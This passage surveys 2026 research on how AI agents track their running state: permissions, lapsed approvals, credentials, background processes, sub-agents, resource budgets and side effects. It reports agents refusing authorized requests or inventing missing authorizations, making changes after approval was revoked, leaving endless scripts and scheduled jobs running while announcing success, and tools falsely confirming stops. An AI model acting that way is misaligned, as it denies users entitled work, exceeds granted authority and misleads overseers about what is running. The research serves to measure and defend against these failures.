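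Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22 percent, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without citing any rule. In another 12 percent, it claimed that an authorization was missing, without any such message from the runtime. These claims became more common when the runtime supplied the list of permissions, because models misread it. Some failures were due more to the test, which stopped each run after five turns, than to the model. Without those cases, completion with full information rises to about 67 percent.

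The models also erred in opposite directions, which the averages hide. Given full information, Grok 4.20 completed 79 percent of authorized requests but refused only 32 percent of unauthorized ones. GPT-5.4 and three others refused nearly all unauthorized requests but completed 33 to 61 percent of authorized ones. Siu and colleagues ran these tests in April and May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models.

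Missing information therefore explains many errors about permissions, but a model can still misread a correct list of them. A runtime can block forbidden calls without relying on the model, at least when it only has to look up the user's permissions. Blocking a call prompted by an untrusted document is harder, because the runtime has to identify which text led the model to make the call.

### Permission that lapses before the agent acts

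An agent might read an approval, spend an hour preparing, and then act after the owner has withdrawn it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws since fixed. In five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen.

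Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks, under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change, out of 36 unless otherwise noted. The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's API refused some of its runs under a cybersecurity rule.

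| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

The first column partly reflects the design of the test. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent's tools couldn't have revealed the change. In the other 14, rereading the records would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in 8 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than the other models, which used it less often. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12 and Qwen2.5-7B in none. A notice doesn't require the agent to check, and the three strongest models almost never made an unauthorized change when they received one.

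Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, in which the service checks the authorization and makes the change in one indivisible step. The service allows the change only if a single justification contains everything required, including a live approval for that exact action and proof that the facts behind the approval still hold. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner issues approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. A service that checked separately for a live approval and for an approval matching the current version would allow the change, because approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second, although no live approval covers version 8. In logical notation, the rule is ∃*J* ∀*s*, meaning that one justification *J* passes every check *s*. The flawed version is ∀*s* ∃*J*, which lets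 each check rely on a different justification.

In a test with two coding tasks, agents fixed a bug and published the result after the owner had, without telling them, revoked their permission to publish to the live system. When the service checked only the code, which passed its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published without permission in all twelve runs. With the full check, which included permission, no unauthorized publication went through. In eleven of the twelve runs, the agent published to staging instead, which it had separate permission to do. The check protects the owner even if the agent's beliefs are out of date, but only if every change passes through it and its rules include every relevant fact.

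### Credentials and links that expire

A credential may stop working while the agent still has permission. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can handle values that expire or that they must pass on exactly. For instance, a signed link, which is a web address that gives temporary access to a file, works only until its deadline and only if every character that the signature covers stays the same. If a service issues a value *o* at time *t* with a lifetime of *τ*, then a copy *o′* used at time *t′* works only if *t* ≤ *t′* < *t* + *τ* and *o′* = *o*.

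Wang and colleagues gave 38 models 33 tasks of this kind, three times each, with a simulated clock. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 77.8 percent. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-5 scored 70.7 percent, GPT-5.1 scored 48.5, and GPT-5.2 scored about 75. All of these models are now old, so the scores don't show how well current agents cope. The scores also don't reflect the models alone, because the benchmark imitates alterations that real software makes, such as cutting off long inputs or re-encoding web addresses.

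Wang and colleagues retried 42 failed GPT-5.1 runs with a hint naming the original error, and 8 succeeded, compared with 6 without a hint. A difference of two runs is too small to support their conclusion that the hints work. They argue more persuasively that hints do little for missed deadlines because an agent that learns it acted too late has no obvious next step. They suggest that services provide machine-readable expiry times so that the runtime can track deadlines for the model.

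### Credentials nobody is keeping track of

An agent can also hold credentials that it never asked for. Suppose it prints a configuration file to look up one setting, and the file contains a database password. The password is now in the agent's context, and in Claude Code it is also in the session's log on disk. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the local files and session records of coding agents can contain access tokens, refresh tokens (which obtain new access tokens) and other credentials. Deleting these files doesn't cancel the credentials.

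This affects how complete an agent's list of its credentials is. An agent that lists only the tokens it requested will leave out the password it happened to read and any key in a file it can open. The PocketOS token would have been missing from such a list until the agent went looking for a token. The benchmarks above measure how agents use permissions and credentials, but none has them list the credentials they hold, so they provide no completeness score for this part of the running state.

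Some agents keep their credentials long after people stop using the agents. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days, and 44 percent hadn't run for 180 days. Of all the agents examined, 19 percent had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned request from outside the company, and they would still have their old access.

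These figures come from a vendor with a commercial interest in the problem, and they describe its own customers, who may not resemble other companies. The 60-day figure also includes agents that are supposed to run once a quarter, though the 180-day figure is less affected by this. Even if the true share is much smaller, an agent that isn't running can't report or give up its credentials, so someone else needs a record of them. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that in most companies nobody owns these agents, so nobody removes their access.

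## Background processes, scheduled tasks and sub-agents

An unused agent can still hold a working key, and a program can keep running long after the agent that started it has stopped. Sometimes the user wants the program to keep running. In the demo example, the monitoring loop has to continue after the command that starts it has finished, so that it can watch the site until Thursday. The loop becomes a problem if it is still requesting the home page in August without the user or the agent knowing.

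### How work detaches from an agent

The simplest way is for a command to return while a program it started, such as a loop, keeps running. On most systems, the agent only has to add an ampersand to the end of the command. The shell, which interprets typed commands, then starts the loop and returns at once. The result the model receives shows that the call succeeded, and perhaps includes a process number, but doesn't cover what the loop does afterwards. Foster points out that an operating system's definition of a process includes no goal and no measure of whether continuing is worthwhile. The system will therefore keep running the loop in the same way months later.

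The runtime can also detach a command by itself, as Claude Code does when one reaches its time limit. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent whose runtime hands such a command to a background manager. The model can request a snapshot of the task or stop it, and the runtime adds a notice to the model's context when the task finishes. This works for a long test suite, but an endless loop never triggers the notice, so the model gets no further information about it unless it requests a snapshot.

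A program can also leave the group of processes it started in. Unix-like operating systems sort processes into groups, and groups into sessions (unrelated to an agent's session with its user), so that one signal, a short instruction such as "pause" or "quit", can reach a whole group. Server programs often start their own session so that they keep running when someone closes the terminal. If the runtime later signals the original group, the shell stops but the program doesn't. Once the program's parent has exited, the operating system gives it a new parent, normally init, the first process on the machine. The process list still includes the program but no longer links it to the agent, and the model may receive a message that the stop succeeded.

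Work can also come back after someone has stopped it. *Wactorz* (2026) describes agents that run code written by a model, under a supervisor program that restarts any agent that crashes. After repeated crashes the supervisor waits longer between attempts, up to an hour, but it never stops trying, because otherwise the agent would stay down until someone noticed. A saved registry brings every such agent back after a reboot. This is useful when people still want the agent, but a process list taken during the hour's wait wouldn't include it, so someone reading the list could reasonably conclude that it was gone. The model receives repeated errors, along with the code, so that it can attempt a repair. With an ordinary scheduled job, the model may receive nothing, because the scheduler can start the program without calling the model.

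Sub-agents are hardest to follow when they run on another machine. *Quine* (2026) runs each sub-agent as an ordinary process on the same computer, so the parent can wait for it, or carry on and check its status through the operating system. Process lists and signals don't work across a network, so the parent depends on messages. If they stop arriving, it can't tell whether the sub-agent has crashed or the connection has failed. Even on one machine, the details of a sub-agent's work may not be saved. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that saves the main conversation but not its sub-agents' messages.

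### Four attempts to start an endless loop

The fourth case study in *Agents of Chaos* began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been keeping the conversation going by stepping in every few messages. Shapira and colleagues then tried four times to produce a real loop over Discord, with requests from someone who didn't own the agents.

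The first two attempts were the monitoring requests described earlier. Ash handled the first well, checking at lengthening intervals and stopping after about three minutes, when it judged the file system stable.

The second request could have trapped Ash in a loop, because every check would alter the file that Ash was checking. Ash handed the work to its two endless scripts and announced "Setup Complete!" The loop then ran in the operating system rather than in the conversation, so the model didn't process any of the rounds.

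The third attempt was the conversation in which Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy. For the fourth, the researcher told both agents to act as relays, each replying to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents went beyond the request by designing a coordination protocol and saving it as a reusable skill. Flux also added a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. The first version of the paper reported that the exchange used about 60,000 tokens over at least nine days. That duration looked doubtful because it implied fewer than 300 tokens an hour, a paragraph or two, from two agents that had to answer every message. The researchers later corrected it to about an hour, with the exchange ending when the agents shut down their own relay jobs.

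This leaves the second attempt as the best evidence of work left running. Shapira and colleagues observe that in both the second and fourth attempts, the agent reported success and moved on once it had created the process or job. "Setup Complete!" was true, and anyone grading the agent by its closing message would have recorded a success. But a monitoring task isn't finished until the monitoring ends, and nothing later in the conversation would have prompted Ash to report that it hadn't ended.

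In the first attempt, the same agent chose a sensible stopping point without help, so the failure isn't universal. The end condition in its request may explain this, but Ash also did the waiting itself through a series of tool calls, so the model had a chance to stop after each result. Each request was run only once, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Researchers could test this by repeating the second request with an end time, such as five o'clock, to see whether the agent builds it into its scripts. The paper also says that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing, which is hard to reconcile with three minutes of checking files.

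### Listing, stopping and resuming

Ash could run any command, so it could have stopped its own scripts. Several coding agents have dedicated tools for listing or stopping background tasks. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools work in three command-line agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran each agent unattended in a fresh container (an isolated environment on a computer), with GPT-6.1 Sol as the model. They judged the results by the container's state, including its process list, not by what the tools reported.

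Claude Code's stop tool reported success and deleted the task from the runtime's list, but the process kept running with init as its new parent. Codex CLI stopped the task properly by sending the equivalent of Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. The researchers attribute the unreliable control to task numbers that can identify the shell that launched a command rather than the command itself, so the shell may end while the command keeps running.

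The false confirmation is worse than a missing tool. The model requests a stop and receives a message that it worked, and the task disappears from the runtime's own list. If the user then asks what is running, the agent will probably answer wrongly, even though it correctly used the information it had. It could check the operating system's process list, but after the confirmation it has no reason to. The error may also defeat a safeguard, because Claude Code stops the background tasks it is tracking when it exits, and it is probably no longer tracking a task that has disappeared from the runtime's list.

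Each of these results held in all five runs per product, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent. Li and colleagues tested particular versions and have told the vendors about the results, so later versions may behave differently.

The researchers also examined what survives when a user resumes a saved session. Resuming restored the conversation but not the live state, as Anthropic's documentation would suggest. In Claude Code, a scheduled task also persisted, although it didn't run in the non-interactive mode that the researchers used. The permission mode, which determines what the agent can do without asking, did not carry over, so the restored text may describe a setting that no longer applies. Even a correct entry can mislead an agent, which might see that an hourly check is scheduled and wrongly report that it is running.

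### Stop signals that missed the simulations

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a stop that failed outside the agent's own tools. The test ran on a single 16-core computer, using software that Metere's company, Enclawed, makes for supervising agents on supercomputers. Sixteen agents running the small open model Gemma 4 each had to launch LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, and report a pressure from the results. A supervisor program controlled each agent. It was meant to pause the agent and everything the agent had launched if the agent's permission to run lapsed, and to kill them all if a security device reported tampering.

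At first, the signals reached the agents but not their simulations. The software that launches LAMMPS runs its process manager in its own session, outside the agent's process group. A supervisor could therefore pause an agent while its simulation kept running. Earlier tests with scripted jobs hadn't exposed the problem because it appeared only when agents launched their own jobs.

Metere's repair sends the signal to the whole process tree, meaning the agent's process and all its descendants. The supervisor finds them by reading which process is the parent of which. It has to do this before sending any signal, because if it killed a parent first, the operating system would give the children a new parent and the supervisor could no longer find them. Killing the tree is a form of recursive shutdown, which stops a process together with everything it started. The supervisor pauses every process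 in the tree, reads the tree again in case a new process has started in the meantime, and then kills them all.

After the repair, Metere cut off the agents' permissions while four simulations were running, and all 16 agents and all four simulations paused. In another test, the supervisor killed one agent after simulated tampering, and that agent's simulation ended within about a tenth of a second. Metere made the software and reports only a single run of each test, but also published the failure that the repair fixed. The method depends on intact links between parent and child processes, so it would probably miss a program whose parent had already exited, such as the one that Claude Code's stop tool left behind. It also can't follow work to another computer.

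In an earlier run, two agents had the opposite problem, because a leftover command kept each one's process running. A text-processing command without an input file waits indefinitely for typed input. The agents had given their final replies, but their processes kept running for about 16 and 24 minutes, until the commands ended. Metere changed the runtime to end any background commands when the agent finishes its turn.

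That rule can also stop work an agent still needs. In the final run, one agent started its simulation in the background and ended its turn with an empty reply. The simulation ended with the turn. A follow-up message started a new process that couldn't reach the simulation, and the agent never reported a pressure. A runtime that cleans up automatically can't distinguish an abandoned command from unfinished work unless it has a record of what each process is for.

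### Three reasons an agent can lose track

An agent can misreport what is running because the model never received the information, received it but later lost it, or is in a runtime that provides no way to check. Each of these problems needs a different fix.

Some processes never appear in the model's context because the runtime starts them itself. *Lancetta how-to #6* (Fazioli, 2026) reports 28 leftover processes holding 2.68 gigabytes of memory on one Mac. According to Fazioli, a coding agent starts a small set of helper processes for each folder it works in, and they run until they receive an instruction to exit. If someone deletes the folder before the session ends, the information needed to shut them down is lost with it. Twelve of the 14 sets were serving folders that no longer existed, and the oldest had been running for 32 hours. After a cleanup, four processes remained. Fazioli makes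 a tool that removes such processes, and a count from one machine doesn't show how common they are, but it does show how they can accumulate without any mistake by the model. The remedy is for the runtime to report or clean up what it starts. Claude Code's false confirmation is a similar case, because the model never received the information that the process had survived.

A model can lose its record of a running process through compaction or a reset. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs for tens of hours. Even with compaction, the agent often fell into idle loops after a few hours, so its developers reset its session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the agent gets a message to update its memory files. If a program survives the reset but the agent didn't write it down, the next session starts without that information. Agents in *Quine* can restart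 themselves in place with an empty context. On a Unix-like system, a process that does this keeps its process ID and its children, so everything it started can keep running after the model's record of it is gone.

*Crustify* (2026) notes that coding agents already keep lasting instructions in files so that the instructions survive compaction. Agents could keep a list of running tasks the same way, but unlike instructions, the list would go out of date whenever a process crashed or finished, so something would have to keep checking it.

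In other cases the model may know that it started something but have no way to check on it. The follow-up to the lost simulation was one such case, and a sub-agent on a remote machine with no status tool would be another. An agent with full shell access can usually list the processes on its own computer, so this limitation matters most for agents with restricted tools and for work on other systems. These agents need a way to request the current status, which a longer memory wouldn't provide.

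An evaluator can often tell these causes apart by comparing the execution log with the text the model received. They would check whether the fact ever appeared in that text, whether it was still there when the user asked, and whether the agent had a tool that could have found it. Ash's two scripts would pass all three checks, so none of these causes explains why they kept running.

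## Tokens, money, time and storage: do agents know what they consume?

Ash's two scripts used processor time for as long as they ran, and its relay conversation with Flux used tokens. An agent's resource use is part of its running state, but it is a quantity, unlike whether a process is running. An estimate of tokens or hours can therefore be slightly off or wrong by a factor of ten.

Suppose the user in the demo example asks on Wednesday how much the agent has spent so far. The model's provider counts every token it charges for, so the agent can answer without any judgement if the runtime supplies a meter. But a meter can't show how much more the agent will spend by Thursday, so the agent has to predict its own future steps and whatever goes wrong along the way.

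With one prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent receives a token budget and learns after each step how many tokens that step used and how many are left. It also has to state beforehand how many tokens each step will take.

Without a token count, models are poor at estimating how much text is in their context. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models how many tokens their context held. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. With longer contexts, the models kept giving the same few figures, such as 9,800. Adding a token count to the text improved the estimates, especially when the count appeared close to the question.

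A token count doesn't give the cost in money, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, broke down the bills for a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. A token the model wrote cost roughly 80 times as much as one it re-read from the provider's cache of already processed text. Re-reading was still the largest part of the bill, because the agent sends its whole conversation to the model again at every step.

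### Estimating what a task still needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more they will use before a run ends. They distinguish an internal budget, the tokens the model generates, from an external budget, the resources its actions commit, such as money, time and stock. If *C*ₖ is the amount used by turn *k* and *C*_T is the total for the whole run, the agent has to estimate the remainder, *R*ₖ = *C*_T − *C*ₖ.

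The researchers recorded an agent doing a task with no budget limit. They then replayed the recording to the same model, stopping after each turn except the last, and asked how much more the task would need. The model could answer with a lower and an upper bound, or with "impossible" to indicate that the task could no longer succeed within the budget. Each question came with an accurate summary of the usage so far, so the models' errors were only in predicting what remained.

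For a run that eventually succeeded, an answer's score is coverage times tightness. Coverage is 1 if the true remainder lies between the bounds and 0 otherwise. Tightness is 1 minus the ratio of the interval's width to the true remainder, with a minimum of 0. If 1,000 tokens remain and the model answers "800 to 1,100", it scores 1 × (1 − 300/1,000) = 0.7. The narrower answer "700 to 950" scores 0 because it excludes 1,000, and "400 to 1,600" scores 0 because its width exceeds the true remainder. "Impossible" also scores 0, since the run succeeded.

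The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. They worked in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with a budget of 2,500 tokens
- Search-R1, which requires several searches to answer a question, with 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, with 160 turns
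- Warehouse, a simulated business that the agent runs for 24 weeks, with limits on spending, time and storage space

In all twenty pairings of a model with an environment, and at every stage of the runs, the models underestimated how much remained more often than they overestimated it. Experience during a run didn't reliably improve their predictions. Gemini became much better at judging whether its Sokoban runs would succeed, but Qwen became worse on SWE-bench.

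In Warehouse, where the number of turns is fixed, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a formula that assumes each remaining turn will use as much money or storage as the average turn so far. The models mostly did better than the formula on storage space, but the formula was often just as good on spending.

Models that completed more tasks weren't reliably better at estimating. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most tasks, but Sonnet's intervals contained the true remainder more often (37 percent of cases against 23). Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 with task success, but they describe it in one place as the correlation for interval accuracy and in another as the one for predicting feasibility. They also say it covers all twenty pairings, but Warehouse has no success rate, which leaves fifteen. With so few points, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly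 below zero to about 0.7, so the study doesn't establish that the two abilities are nearly unrelated.

### Stopping a run that will fail

The models also recognised failure late. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60 percent of the budget, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the runtime had ended each run at the first "impossible", it would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

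| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | "Impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Savings this large are surprising when most warnings come late. One reason is that the policy acts on a single "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer a turn later, whereas the 70 percent figure is an average over many answers. The environments also differed, with the largest savings in Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to none in Search-R1, where most runs were too short for a warning to come in time.

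The savings don't account for the resources a live system would consume by asking the question at every turn. Whether the policy is worthwhile also depends on the value of a finished task. Losing four successes in a hundred may be acceptable for searches that use few resources but not for urgent repairs. A runtime could instead pass the warning to the user and let them decide.

Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve the estimates, at least on the kind of task used for training.

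### Predicting the bill before the work starts

A user who has to approve a task needs an estimate before the agent starts. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to predict their own token use on 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could look through the code and run commands first, but it had to give an estimate instead of fixing the bug. They compared the predictions with the average token use in four actual runs.

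The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's predictions of the tokens it would write, which accounts for about 15 percent of the variation between tasks. Most models were worse at predicting the tokens they would read. All of them underestimated both kinds, especially the tokens they would read, which actually numbered in the millions.

Some of this error is unavoidable because an agent can't know in advance how much a particular run will consume. Two runs of the same task by the same agent can differ by up to 30 times, although the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. An agent could give a wide range, but that wouldn't correct a tendency to guess too low.

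Predictions also use tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task. GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many tokens on the estimate as on the task, and its predictions still correlated moderately with actual use. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-prediction could flag tasks likely to be expensive but isn't precise enough for quoting a price.

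### Can an outside forecaster do better?

The runtime could make the prediction instead. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a forecaster from conventional statistical models trained on records of past runs. It doesn't call a language model, and its updates during a software task take about 33 milliseconds in total.

The forecaster uses the fact that an agent pays again at each step for everything already in its context. It divides a run into segments and describes each one by the number of calls *n*, the growth of the context *g*, and the extra cost *b* beyond re-reading the context that existed when the segment began. If segment B follows segment A, which starts with a context of *L* tokens, the two together cost

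(*n*_A + *n*_B) × *L* + *b*_A + *b*_B + *n*_B × *g*_A

People easily overlook the last term. If an agent reads a log that adds 5,000 tokens to its context and then makes ten more calls, those calls use an extra 50,000 input tokens in total.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the forecaster on 240 tasks with six models, using 11,712 recorded runs. They compared it with the agent's own prediction and with three methods for predicting the length of a model's output. Before a task began, the forecaster's average error was about 2 percent larger than that of the best rival in each test. Once the agent was working and the forecaster could update after each call, its error was about 28 percent smaller.

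In the paper's detailed comparisons, which cover two models on two sets of tasks, the forecaster's error was 5 to 24 percent smaller than the agent's own at the start of a run and 27 to 38 percent smaller during it. The agents were also too confident. In tests with repeated runs, the ranges they predicted before a task should have contained the true total 90 percent of the time but did so only 53 percent of the time. The forecaster's ranges, which were much wider, contained it 82 percent of the time.

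The forecaster had an advantage because it had learned from past runs on the same sets of tasks. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its error during a run was 47 percent larger than the agent's, but 15 percent smaller once it had seen 20 examples of the new kind. An outside forecaster is therefore better for routine work with good records, while the agent's own estimate is better for unfamiliar kinds of task. In a fairer test of the agent's judgement, the agent would see the same records first.

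In a replay of recorded runs, stopping rules based on the forecasts used 21 percent fewer tokens than a fixed limit, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. A run could end in failure and still count, so the result doesn't show how many of the solved tasks would still be solved under these rules.

### Elapsed time

A model has no clock, as Waites pointed out, so it must get the time from its context or a tool. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) adds that a model lacks information about its own speed, because that depends on the hardware and the provider's load. In the paper's tests, GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically estimated that short tasks would take four to six times as long as they did.

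*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on 222 tasks: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The agents forecast how long each task would take them, and on 23 tasks they also estimated afterwards how long they had taken. In a third test, they had to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The table gives typical errors as factors, so 2× means an estimate of twice or half the true time.

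| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Error of forecasts | Error afterwards, without time cues | Runs within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× | 5.4× | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× | about 2.6× | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× | about 2.6× | 4% |

The agents estimated the time they had already spent accurately when they had timing information. They were almost exactly right when a tool showed them elapsed time. Sol's typical error was 7 percent when it had only the timestamps and tool durations in an ordinary session. Its error rose to the 5.4× in the table only when the researchers removed those cues, and most of that error came from short science questions.

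An agent that has a clock may not check it in time. In one run, Fable was asked to take 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after fifteen. Fable had the smallest forecasting error but was by far the worst at keeping to a requested time, so the two abilities are separate. An agent can also end on time without working the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

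The agents overestimated time, while the models in the token studies underestimated tokens. Garikaparthi suggests that models base their time estimates on how long people take, which they know from their training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled person would take about four times as long as it would. The token studies used older models, so the contrast may not hold for any single agent. Even so, a cautious time estimate doesn't guarantee a cautious cost estimate.

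### Room left in the context window

An agent that misjudges the space left in its context window may stop too early or compact text that it still needs. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context anxiety" for models giving up on a puzzle because they say it would exceed their limits, although they have enough tokens to solve it. Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 percent, and the others underestimated them by 19 percent. The models gave these estimates after answering, so the result doesn't show that a bad estimate made them give up. The models are also old, and the share of failures that involved context anxiety ranged from 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

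In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models a live indicator of how full their context was, a warning near the limit, and a tool for compacting whichever parts of the history they chose. With a small window of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56 percent of questions about a large set of documents, compared with 21 percent when the runtime compacted automatically. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same indicator but compacted in only 4 percent of tasks. After a warning, it usually gave its final answer instead of making room to continue.

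The indicator gave no guidance on when to act, and an instruction to wait until the context was 85 percent full made a large difference. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at about 84 percent with the instruction and at 29 percent without it. With limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction. Devoto and colleagues suggest that some models compact early because their training penalised long outputs.

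### Storage that nobody asked for

In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the files that eight agent frameworks leave on the disk. Their benchmark, AgentFootprint, runs each task in a fresh environment and compares the files before and after. It separates the files the agent produced for the task from the residue, which is everything the framework wrote for itself, such as logs and saved copies of the conversation.

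All eight frameworks used the same model, tools and tasks. Among the five that kept files and answered every question correctly, the residue ranged from 0.32 megabytes per task with CrewAI to 5.10 with LangGraph. In a test where the agent only had to write a 39-byte summary, the residue was up to 24,033 times as large as the summary. That ratio is extreme because the summary was so short. In a real price-quoting system, one task left 79 megabytes of residue and 2.6 megabytes of files the customer wanted, a ratio of about 30.

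The data an agent leaves behind can also grow faster than the work it does. In one test, an agent read the same 2-kilobyte status file 200 times, as an agent watching a website might, and LangGraph left 323 megabytes of data. LangGraph saves the whole history at every step, so it stores the first reading about 200 times, the second about 199 times, and so on. Over the range tested, doubling the number of readings multiplied its storage by about 3.3.

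Some of the data agents leave behind is useful, since people may need it to resume a task or find out what went wrong. SmolAgents left nothing, so there was nothing to recover. The OpenAI Agents SDK kept enough to reconstruct the conversation in 0.33 megabytes. LangGraph used 5.10 megabytes, which is more than that purpose requires, though its files may support other kinds of recovery.

Yu and colleagues measured disk use but did not ask the agents what files they had left behind. An agent would probably have little to report, because the framework writes these files without mentioning them in the model's context. The agent could find many of them by checking the disk, but only the framework's developers can easily change how much the framework saves.

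In the fifth case study of *Agents of Chaos*, the agents knew about some of the storage they were using. A researcher who didn't own the two agents, Doug and Mira, asked them to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added to it with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the owner confirmed that the email server had stopped working. According to Shapira and colleagues, the agents never told their owner that their storage use was growing.

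The attachments are weak evidence about the agents, because a mailbox fills up whether or not an agent reads it. The memory files are better evidence, since the agents created them for a stranger and could have told the owner. Shapira and colleagues don't report how large these files became, but text from a few conversations would take up very little of a 20-gigabyte disk. A size limit would have had no effect at that stage, but a rule requiring agents to tell the owner about any lasting file they make for someone else would have applied from the first message.

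## Side effects, and what agents believe about them

A side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task neither asked for nor needed. The files that Doug and Mira kept about a stranger were side effects. Identifying a side effect therefore requires judging both what the agent caused and what the task needed.

To judge what the agent caused, an evaluator compares the present state with a baseline. One possible baseline is the state before the agent started. In the demo example, if customers place forty orders on the user's site between Monday and Thursday, the database has forty more records than it had on Monday, although the agent had nothing to do with them. Another possible baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing. This comparison excludes the orders, which would exist either way, but still includes the weakened protection against rapid requests,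 because nobody else would have changed it.

The do-nothing baseline is closer to what people mean by "cause", but nobody can observe it. If the site slows down on Wednesday, the user can't rerun the week without the agent to see whether its requests were the cause.

Neither baseline shows what the task needed. The principal has to decide that, and often hasn't thought about it. The user in the example has no opinion about the configuration file until someone mentions it. A benchmark has to decide in advance, as Zhang and colleagues did when they listed the forbidden actions for each task. But their lists cover authorization, which is a different question, because something the agent was free to create, such as a folder of old screenshots, can still be a side effect.

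### Penalties for impact

Researchers worked on side effects before language models could run commands. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward depends only on the box. They suggest penalising an agent for its impact on its surroundings, but note that an agent penalised for any departure from the starting state would try to stop everyone else from changing things too. Measuring impact against what would happen if the agent did nothing has its own difficulty, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

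Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed a measure called relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach than they would be under the baseline. Smashing a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the penalty is large. The penalty for moving the vase a metre is very small, because the agent can move it back.

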